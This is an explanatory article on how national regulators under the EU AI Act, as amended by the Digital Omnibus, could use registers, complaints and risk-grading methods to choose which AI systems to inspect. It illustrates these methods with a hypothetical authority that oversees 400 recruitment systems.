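# Data-driven risk assessment tools used by national regulators of AI systems

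## National AI regulators and the decisions their tools inform

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) use data-driven risk assessment tools to judge how dangerous AI systems are or which of them need attention. The data can be entries in a register, accident reports, complaints, company documents or technical test results. The method for assessing the data can be a points table in a spreadsheet or a statistical model. Regulators use these tools because they can examine only a small part of their market and need a way to choose it.

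The main relevant law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems, such as the CV-sorting and credit-scoring software listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Chatbots and image generators face lighter transparency requirements, and most other systems face almost no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which companies build into many kinds of products.

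Most duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a CV sorter to a bank that uses it to hire staff, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### Who supervises what

National bodies do most of the supervising. Each of the 27 member states must name at least one market surveillance authority. These authorities check AI systems on the market or in use and can order their correction or withdrawal. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, their powers include remote monitoring, access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

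Member states must also name a notifying authority, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, distinguishes from the market surveillance authority by timing. The notifying authority is responsible for checks before a high-risk system reaches the market, and it designates independent testing organisations ("notified bodies") to carry them out. The market surveillance authority acts afterwards. Only this authority has to decide where in a whole market to look, so most of the risk assessment tools are its own.

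A state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them its single point of contact. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) describes this role in *Single Point of Contact* as the central address for the AI Office and the authorities of other member states.

The AI Office is a unit of the European Commission. It has always been the only supervisor of general-purpose models. Since the summer of 2026 it has also been the only supervisor of some AI systems, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law with the short name Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 of the Act. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Office two groups of systems:

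- systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions to the first group: systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

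Recruitment is not among the exceptions. If a start-up builds a CV sorter on another company's model, the national authority supervises the start-up, but if the model's own developer sells a CV sorter, the AI Office supervises that developer. An employer who uses the developer's product still answers to the national authority, because the Office has exclusive competence over deployers only when they belong to the same group as the provider. The Office would also supervise a candidate-ranking function inside LinkedIn, which the Commission designated as a very large platform in 2023. A national authority therefore needs to know whose model each product uses before it can tell whether it supervises the provider.

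When a national authority suspects a provider within the Office's jurisdiction of breaking the rules, it can send the Office a reasoned request through its single point of contact. The Office then has four months to report whether it will act.

Two other types of supervisor have narrower roles. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions and can fine them. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can demand any documentation under the Act that they need to fulfil their mandates. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating a complaint about discriminatory hiring would therefore depend on how well the market surveillance authority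 keeps its files.

### What applies now and what waits

The amendment also moved the dates. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update of October 2026, and the amending regulation together give this schedule:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces |
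| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of all rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
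| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Since August 2026, supervisors have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share this work. The Commission can now also evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

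The AI Act requirements that matter most for a national authority's risk tools do not yet apply. A regulator can already act against a chatbot that poses as a human recruiter, but it cannot use the Act to penalise a CV sorter for poor training data or inadequate human oversight until those requirements start in December 2027. No authority has enforced them yet, so nobody can train or check a risk tool on the results of past AI Act inspections of high-risk systems.

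Even after December 2027, the rules will not cover some high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on sale before the rules began to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from then on, although systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority will therefore need each product's date of sale and history of changes.

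Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical specification recognised by the EU for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The delay affects inspectors as much as companies, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard each authority has to work out what level is appropriate for a given system, such as a tool that sorts CVs.

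### Which authorities exist so far

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026, Marcelin counted single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the European Commission's list. Three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked as still awaiting final adoption of the national decision.

In a fuller count dated 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country, found that nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France, Germany and Spain, had a bill before parliament, had made an announcement or had named only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. All 27 had identified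 their fundamental rights bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

The Commission's count of eight is based on its list of contact points, while the Institute's count of nine covers countries that have filled both posts. Four of the Institute's nine were missing from the Commission's list. Other counts use different criteria. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) included authorities that governments had only announced or proposed, as well as those they had designated. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) looked for national AI laws in force and found them in four of 21 countries.

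Sources differ widely on Denmark. The Institute lists a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names three market surveillance authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article from 6 August, reported that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. It can be said with some confidence that about a third of member states had both authorities in place ten months after the deadline. Some of the others have probably followed since. The lower house of the Polish parliament, for instance, had passed its bill a few days before the June count.

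Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in national governance, along with late standards, among the reasons for amending the law. National authorities shared their early experience of market surveillance on 18 November 2026 at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Countries also differ in how many authorities they use. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland spread market surveillance over some 15 existing bodies, as Euronews (2025) reported, and a Dutch bill proposes ten. The number of authorities determines where a risk tool's data are held. One office in Cyprus can hold everything known about a provider, but in Ireland a firm that sells both medical and recruitment software may have files with different regulators, who will see a pattern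 across its products only if they pool those files.

Regulators outside the EU have the same task, with or without a general AI law. Norway, where the AI Act does not apply yet, has picked its communications authority as coordinating supervisor. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices that contain AI, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees the safety of vehicles with automated driving. Both agencies have to work out from reports and other data which of many products may be hurting people. They have done this for far longer than any authority under the AI Act, so much of the usable evidence about risk tools comes from sectors like theirs.

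### What counts as a regulator's tool

Several other things go by the name of AI risk assessment, and the differences matter in practice.

The Act's own risk categories come closest to a regulator's tool, but they cannot help an authority choose between systems in the same category. The Act classes a system as "high-risk" mainly according to its purpose, so the class includes nearly every CV sorter, however carefully it was made.

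Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce that system's risks throughout its life. The provider knows the product in detail and has a commercial interest in the outcome of the assessment. The regulator, by contrast, must compare hundreds of products while knowing little about each.

Conformity assessment is a pass-or-fail check, made before sale, of whether a particular system meets the requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act requires a third-party assessment only for some biometric systems and for products that already need one under other EU law. Providers of ordinary recruitment software assess their own products, so these may reach the market without any independent body having examined them.

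Compliance checkers are questionnaires, often online, that vendors and advisers offer to companies. A company describes its system and receives a list of the duties that probably apply. This works when the company wants to know the answer and replies honestly, but a regulator also has to allow for companies that reply carelessly or don't use the checker at all.

A regulator's tool can still use all of these. From December 2027, for example, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority can use those results as data, bearing in mind that the organisations it supervises wrote them.

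### Four decisions and an invented example

A hypothetical national market surveillance authority will serve as a running example. It has 400 recruitment systems on its market, which sort CVs, rank candidates or score recorded interviews, and it can carry out 20 inspections a year. Both numbers are invented. The year is 2028, so the high-risk requirements apply. For simplicity, the example assumes that all 400 systems come under those requirements and that all 400 providers answer to this authority rather than to the AI Office.

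An authority that inspects 20 of the 400 AI systems on its market each year covers 5% of them and would need 20 years to inspect them all. If it chose the 20 at random each year, a given system would have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of going five years without an inspection. Most providers could reasonably expect no inspection while their current product is on sale. The authority's results therefore depend almost entirely on which 20 systems it picks and what it learns about the other 380 without inspecting them.

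Data can inform four different decisions here.

The example assumes that 400 systems exist, but a real authority would not know that number at the start. It would have a register, some company websites and perhaps a survey of employers. If its list holds only 300 of the systems, inspectors who follow a ranking of that list will not reach the other 100, which may include systems from the providers who take the law least seriously.

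Providers must report serious incidents, and rejected applicants may complain. The authority tries to learn from these reports and complaints which products cause harm, and how much. Raw counts are easy to misread. If one system receives thirty complaints and another receives two, the difference may only mean that the first handles fifteen times as many applications.

**What to inspect.** When an authority chooses which AI system to inspect, it needs reason to think that inspecting that system will be worth more than inspecting another. It does not need to know that the system is unlawful, or even probably unlawful. A rough risk score can therefore be useful, provided it works better than the alternatives, including random selection.

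To decide **whether a system breaks the rules**, the authority needs evidence about that system, from its documents, its data and its behaviour under test. Its rank among the 400 is irrelevant. Under the amended Act, the AI Office may open an investigation on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, but before finding one it must send the operator its preliminary findings and respect the operator's rights of defence, including access to the file. A high risk score might help supply the grounds for suspicion, but it could not establish a breach, because a score based on, say, the provider's size, sector and past complaints describes systems of that kind and contains no evidence of what this one did to any applicant.

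## What is measured when an AI system is called risky

The AI Act uses the word "risk" in three different ways, and anyone who builds a risk assessment tool has to choose between them.

In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Risk itself is a matter of degree, which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Under Article 79, an authority can also find that a particular system "presents a risk", a term taken from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. A product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest more than is reasonable and acceptable given its purpose and foreseeable use. For AI systems, the protected interests include fundamental rights.

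A high-risk system can be safe. Suppose one of the 400 providers in the running example sells a CV sorter to hospitals, regularly tests it for unfair differences between groups of applicants and finds none. The hospitals' recruiters read every application anyway and use the ranking only to decide which to read first. Harm is unlikely, but the sorter is still high-risk because it ranks job applicants. (The Act lets providers take some listed systems out of the category if these pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, as a candidate ranker does.)

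AI systems that are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as general chatbots and companion apps, can still be dangerous. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes growing concern about the effects of these chatbots and apps on mental health. It mentions a rise in chatbot-related psychosis cases and a lawsuit against OpenAI by American parents after their teenage son's suicide. The authority expects the true number of incidents to be higher than the known number, because some never become visible.

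An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and can act if the system breaks the Act's rules. Article 82 also lets the authority act on high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still present a risk. In both cases, the authority finds that a system presents a risk by investigating it. So a tool that compares 400 recruitment systems, all high-risk and most never investigated, has to estimate risk in the sense of Article 3(2).

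### Probability and severity

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found several defensible readings of "probability", "severity" and "combination" in that definition, and no official method for choosing among them.

A probability of harm means little unless the assessor states which event it refers to. If a fault makes a CV sorter wrongly reject one applicant in 10,000, the probability of harm per application is 0.01%. If the sorter handles 50,000 applications a year, the probability that it wrongly rejects at least one person during the year is above 99%. A provider that wants a low risk rating will quote the per-application figure, although both figures describe the same fault.

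Rare harms are also difficult to measure. Suppose a provider checks 300 applications and finds no errors. Dividing errors by cases gives an estimated error rate of zero. But if the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 cases, so a cautious regulator might assume 1%. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first method benefits providers who collect little data, because harms that nobody has looked for get a probability of zero. They call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking".

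The usual way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them and add up the results for all possible harms:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E and s(E) is its severity. Under this formula, an extreme harm with a tiny probability can score lower than a trivial harm that happens every day, and many people would object to a regulator who ignored the extreme one. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act puts severity first. It bans some practices, such as most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, regardless of how often they lead to harm, and low probability matters only afterwards, as a reason to treat a system more leniently.

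A severity-first rule also saves work for an authority with few staff. The authority can sort its 400 systems by the worst harm they could plausibly cause an applicant, then estimate probabilities only for those above a threshold. If it started with probability instead, it would drop some systems with rare but grave faults before anyone considered how grave they were.

### How the EU grades dangerous products

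Market surveillance authorities for toys, tools and household goods have graded risk by a common method for years. The current version is Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024 and continues the approach of earlier guidelines. When an authority acts against a product graded as a serious risk, it must alert the other member states through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. For lower grades, an alert is generally optional.

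The method has five steps:

1. Describe how the product could hurt someone, in three to five steps that lead from the defect to the injury. The first scenario should involve an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way.
2. Give the injury a severity level. Level 1 needs only basic treatment, normally without a doctor. Level 2 may need a hospital visit and can limit the person for up to six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay and more than six months of impaired functioning, or permanent loss of a function. Level 4 could be fatal or cause more than about 10% disability.
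3. Estimate the probability of each step in the scenario and multiply these together.
4. Look up the grade in a grid.
5. Repeat this for other scenarios and keep the highest grade.

This is the grid:

| Probability during the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
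| Above 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Above 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Above 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In a hypothetical case, inspectors suspect that a stepladder has a weak hinge. They estimate a probability of 1/20 that the hinge cracks during the ladder's life, 1/5 that it then gives way under someone, and 1/30 that the fall breaks that person's hip. The overall probability is 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/30 = 1/3,000. A broken hip is severity 3, and at this probability the risk is graded high.

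Two other scenarios begin with the same two steps. If half of all falls cause only bruises, the probability of bruising is 1/200, and at severity 1 the grade is low. If one fall in 3,000 is fatal, the probability of death is 1/300,000, and at severity 4 the grade is medium. The ladder's overall grade is the highest of the three, which is high.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the previous step has happened. The estimates are less reliable. If another inspector thought the hinge twice as likely to crack and a fall twice as likely to break a hip, the result would be 1/750 and the grade would rise to serious. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) called product risk assessment "a subjective process" on *Safety Gate*, its web page about the earlier guideline. The 2024 version still relies on the inspector's estimates.

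For certain well-documented dangers, such as small parts that come off toys for children under three, authorities may presume a serious risk without calculating it, which limits subjectivity in those cases. Nobody has yet drawn up a list of such dangers for AI systems, and doing so would require experience of many confirmed cases.

### Why ranks should not be multiplied

Many organisations use a cruder method. They rank severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiply the two ranks. If they use the Commission's severity scale, a very rare death (severity 4, probability 1) scores 4, the same as a slightly less rare sprain (severity 2, probability 2).

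The two harms might be equally important, but the ranks cannot establish this because they give only the order of the levels, not how much worse a death is than a sprain or how much more likely probability 2 is than probability 1. An authority could just as well number the four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 16. The first harm would then score 16 and the second would still score 4, although neither product had changed.

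The EU grid avoids this by grading each cell separately. If its eight probability bands are numbered from the bottom, a severity-4 harm in band 3 and a severity-2 harm in band 6 both have a rank product of 12, but the grid grades the first as high and the second as serious.

The grid also determines how much injuries of different severity count relative to each other. Each step up from severity 2 to 3, or from 3 to 4, lowers the probability needed for a given grade by a factor of ten, so in effect one death counts roughly the same as ten severe injuries or a hundred moderate ones. Readers can see these ratios and dispute them, whereas a product of ranks hides them.

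### The same method applied to a CV sorter

Annex II allows authorities to use the method for public interests other than health and safety, and has a second column of severity descriptions for them. These descriptions rank harm by how hard it is to undo. At level 1 the effect usually disappears soon without specialist help, at level 2 reversing the effect takes time and a specialist, at level 3 reversing it takes significant specialist effort, and at level 4 the effect is irreversible in several respects. Examples of these interests include the environment, property and public security. The annex does not mention fundamental rights, although its list is open-ended.

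Suppose the authority in the running example has tested a CV sorter and found that it gives lower scores to people who took parental leave. The first step of the scenario is therefore certain. The authority estimates a probability of 1/10 that the lower score puts a suitable applicant below the cut-off, and 1/2 that no recruiter then notices and she loses an interview. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/20, which belongs in the grid's "above 1/100" row.

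Then the authority has to choose a severity level. If it reasons that the applicant can apply elsewhere next week, the harm is level 1 and the grade is medium. If it reasons that she would need a lawyer to reverse the decision, the harm is level 2 and the grade is serious. Whether the alert is optional or compulsory therefore depends on what the inspector imagines the applicant would do next.

A harm that the law could easily reverse may be permanent in practice if the person harmed doesn't know what happened and so does nothing. Someone who falls off a ladder knows it, and a hospital may record the injury. By contrast, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online recruitment assessments in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate, which makes it hard or even impossible for the candidate to challenge them.

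The annex uses the probability of harm over the product's lifetime, which makes sense for a ladder in one household but causes trouble for a CV sorter that may process tens of thousands of people. An applicant with a parental-leave gap has a 1 in 20 chance of losing an interview because of the sorter, but the probability that it does this to at least one applicant over its lifetime is close to 1. At severity 1, switching from the per-applicant probability to the lifetime probability is alone enough to raise the grade from medium to high.

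Neither version accounts for how many people lose out. If 4,000 such applicants a year go through the sorter, about 200 of them lose an interview. If a smaller product with the same fault handles 16 such applicants a year, fewer than one a year loses an interview on average. Both products get the same grade when risk is calculated per applicant.

A scenario about one person also cannot establish discrimination, because that requires a comparison between groups. Suitable applicants without a gap sometimes fall below cut-offs too, so the authority needs to test the system statistically to find out whether this happens more often to comparable applicants with a gap.

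Despite these problems, the method would work much as intended for a surgical robot or an AI component that controls a lift. The Commission also left room to adapt it for rights. Recital 9 of the delegated regulation allows the criteria to differ for other public interests and gives a special role to the groups in which national authorities from each sector cooperate. An authority that used the grid for recruitment before such a group had agreed on severity levels would largely have to make up its own.

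### A model based on scenarios

An academic proposal tries to capture more of the circumstances. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, took their starting point from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which explains the danger of a flood, say, by more than the height of the water. Their model has four main factors:

- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm, such as poor training data or a system that nobody can interpret.
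- **Exposure** covers the people and values within its reach, such as job applicants and their right to equal treatment.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes those people easier to hurt, for example poverty or disability.
- **Response** means the safeguards that already exist, such as human review or data protection law.

The factors can reinforce one another. If a CV sorter has learned bias from an employer's past hiring decisions, that bias is harder to discover when nobody can see how the sorter weighs a CV. The same sorter can therefore be dangerous at one employer and fairly harmless at another where recruiters check its results. A regulator who rated only the product would miss this difference.

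The assessor uses the factors to estimate likelihood and severity, then looks them up in a matrix with five levels of each. Each cell gives one of four risk categories: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. For a "serious" harm, a likelihood below 20% gives minimal risk, 20–60% gives high risk and anything above 60% gives unacceptable risk. An employer who introduced proper human review could in principle move a system from high to minimal risk. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in some cells differently.

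A second stage tests whether the category is proportionate. It uses a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how much the rules for that category interfere with the value the AI system serves, such as public safety. C is how important it is in this situation to protect a competing value, such as privacy. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two values. Each gets a number from the series 1, 2, 4, 16. A result below 1 suggests the rules are too weak. A result above 4 suggests they interfere with the first value far more than they protect the second.

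The proposal includes a worked example about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The interference is 16 and the other three values are 4, so W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4. This is just within the acceptable range, so the strict category stands. If the competing value were 2 instead of 4, W would be 8 and the category would have to change. Whether the law should forbid the software depends on one step on a scale that has no unit. Another of the proposal's illustrations uses the value 8, which is not in the series.

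Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and that their model assumes values can be compared. They also worked from drafts of the Act. In one of the three uses they proposed, the Commission would set the main factors and weights and national authorities would assess particular cases, but they considered this the least practicable of the three. Their list of factors is probably more useful to a market surveillance authority than their formula, because inspectors can use the list to decide what to ask an employer without assigning any numbers.

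### HUDERIA

The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Public bodies and companies can use it to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not prescribe a formula for calculating risk.

The Council of Europe's assessment tool has four parts. Assessors first collect facts about the AI system and its setting, and decide whether it needs a closer look. They may then consult the people it could affect. Next they assess the possible harms in detail, and finally they plan how to reduce those harms and how the people affected can obtain a remedy. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system that turns out to be biased against certain groups, for which the plan might be to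 adjust the algorithm or add human checks. Assessors repeat the review when the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA describes each harm by four variables. For the CV sorter with the parental-leave fault, they might look like this:

- **Scale**, the gravity of the harm: a lost interview, which matters more to someone with few other vacancies to apply for.
- **Scope**, the number of people affected and the duration: about 200 a year, for as long as the fault remains.
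- **Reversibility**: low, if the applicants never find out.
- **Probability**: 1/20 for each applicant with a gap.

This fills a gap in the product grid, which leaves out the number of people affected. The guidance also includes a question about what proportion of a particular group the system affects. A fault that harms 200 out of 50,000 applicants harms 0.4% of them, but if all 200 belong to a group of 4,000, it harms 5% of that group.

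The Council of Europe does not prescribe how to combine the four variables. It suggests that users may want to establish a method, such as a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules, which might take account of both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. This freedom suits a hospital considering one system but is a problem for a regulator with 400, because two teams could describe the same fault in the same way and still give it different priorities. An authority that adopted HUDERIA for its own ranking would have to write its own rule for combining the variables. It would also have to shorten the procedure, since it would struggle to consult applicants about every product on its list.

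### Can harms to rights share a scale?

One objection to all these methods is that nobody can put harms to fundamental rights on a single scale. Some parts of the argument for this objection are stronger than others.

Judges evidently regard some violations of rights as worse than others, even though a verdict finds only that an employer, for example, has discriminated or has not. Gasiola and colleagues cite case law in which the EU's Court of Justice weighs how serious an interference with a right is to decide whether it is proportionate. In another case, the EU's courts awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a non-EU country.

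The objection that different rights have no common unit is harder to answer. Money can measure lost property and sometimes lost wages, but hardly freedom of expression. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues reply that harms can still be ranked. Courts do this whenever they decide that, say, data protection outweighs a firm's freedom to do business in a given case. But a ranking does not allow harms to be added up. An authority may be able to use it to determine that losing a job is worse than losing an interview, but not whether one lost job is worse than 200 lost interviews, and choices between products often take that form.

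People also disagree about what the rights require. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) calls this "normative ambiguity". One inspector may consider a CV sorter fair if equally qualified men and women get equal scores, while another may want it to shortlist equal shares of both. The same data can meet the first standard but not the second. Choosing the measure is a political decision, and the person who makes it may be a technician or a supplier with no mandate to do so.

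Regulators need not stop rating such harms altogether, although that is the usual conclusion. The authority in the running example can inspect 20 of 400 systems. If it refuses to compare harms, it must still choose which 20 to inspect, perhaps by the order in which complaints arrived, which favours applicants who know how to complain. Despite their doubts, Orwat and colleagues argue that regulators need reasonably clear criteria, both to avoid arbitrary decisions and to defend their decisions against legal challenges. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, likewise considers risk management the most suitable way to decide which risks are acceptable.

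Because harms have no common unit, it is safer for an authority to rate different kinds of harm separately than to merge them into one score at the start. Suppose system A causes 200 applicants a year to miss out on an interview, system B does the same to 20, and system C has exposed the recorded interviews of 3,000 people. If the harms are otherwise alike, A ranks above B on any view. Comparing A with C requires weighing equal treatment against privacy, a judgment that the authority's leadership should make and write down. The authority can also try several weightings, in line with the advice of Gasiola and colleagues to estimate risk under more than one interpretation. If A ranks above C under every weighting that anyone seriously defends, the disagreement over weightings does not affect the inspection plan.

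This kind of rating determines only which systems get attention first. An applicant who is unlawfully rejected has the same rights whether the system responsible ranks first or 350th on the list.

### Rating a country instead of a system

Some published risk overviews rate something other than AI systems. The one in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's February 2026 report rates how well the Netherlands as a whole controls AI and algorithms in nine areas, using four labels: "on course", "needs attention", "needs heightened attention" and "insufficient progress".

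| Area | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, awareness and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Legal framework and powers for supervision | Attention | Insufficient progress |
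| Usable harmonised standards | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Knowledge of incidents and lessons from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk control and auditing in organisations | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Three labels changed. The label for the ecosystem improved, which the authority attributes to investment and new initiatives. Those for supervision and standards worsened because the supervisory powers and the standards were still not in place. Supervision had been declining for longer. A year earlier, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) still rated it as on course. All these labels date from before the EU postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026.

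The labels rest mostly on judgment. The table explains each in a sentence or two, without an indicator or threshold that would let an outsider reproduce it. Some of the reasons are easy to check, such as the absence of suitable standards, but others are not. The authority labels public trust "on course", for example, even though it describes that trust as fragile in the explanation next to the label. It adds that the demands on control rise every year as AI spreads, so an area can improve and keep the same label, which makes the overview a poor way to track change over time.

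The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also has a stake in some of the results, because it rates the powers and framework for AI supervision and, in the same report, asks the new Dutch government to invest in supervisors' capacity. Its complaint about missing powers may be justified, but readers should take this interest into account.

The overview can help a parliament or ministry decide where to spend money, but it cannot help an inspector choose between two CV sorters because it contains no information about either. The authority also could not have worked out the national picture by adding up ratings of individual products, because public information about which recruitment systems are available in the Netherlands and which organisations use them is limited, according to the same report.

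## Finding and classifying AI systems from registers and documents

To list recruitment systems, an authority needs a source that covers the whole market. The AI Act provides for such a source, an EU database in which companies must enter their own high-risk systems. The authority has to find any systems missing from the database by other means.

### What the EU database will contain

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires three groups to register. A provider must register itself and its system before putting a high-risk system from Annex III on the market. A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must also register it, but with fewer details. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system before it begins. Private deployers have no such duty, so the database will list the CV-sorting tools on the market but not the companies that use them.

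This database excludes AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, unless Annex III also lists its use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the fields. The European Commission's *Article 71* contains the access rules.

| Entry | Main fields | Who can see it |
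|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, entered by its provider | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, short description of input data and operating logic, status (such as on sale or recalled), any notified body's certificate, member states where it is available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Everyone |
| Listed system that its provider declares not high-risk | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, the exemption claimed, status | Everyone |
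| Use of a high-risk system by a public authority | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection | Everyone |
| Systems for police, migration, asylum and border control | A shorter version of the entries above, without the operating logic, instructions or impact assessments | The Commission and the national authorities that supervise these areas |
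| Test of a system in real-world conditions | Provider and deployers involved, short description, summary of the test plan, any suspension | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission, unless the provider agrees to publication |

The public part must be machine-readable, so an authority can download all the entries and sort them by purpose or country. Journalists and rejected applicants can do the same, which gives outsiders some check on the regulator. The entries on real-world tests may alert authorities to products that are not yet on sale.

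The database has no field for a product's general-purpose model or its date of first sale, which help determine who supervises the product and whether the high-risk rules apply to it. The instructions or the declaration of conformity may contain clues to both. The database also has no field for the number of people a system processes or for its test results. Providers keep the source code and training data until an authority asks for them.

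### Systems that a provider declares not high-risk

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, the conditions might cover tools like these:

- a program that converts CVs into a single format (a narrow procedural task);
- a program that polishes a recruiter's finished assessment (improving completed human work);
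- a program that alerts a manager when a recruiter's scores depart from their usual pattern (detecting deviations, without replacing the human assessment);
- a program that translates foreign CVs before a recruiter reads them (a preparatory task).

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work.

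The provider alone decides whether its system qualifies, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome. In 2025 the European Commission nevertheless proposed abolishing registration for these systems. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of slides for member states, called this a proportionate way to cut costs because other safeguards would remain. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a possible enforcement loophole.

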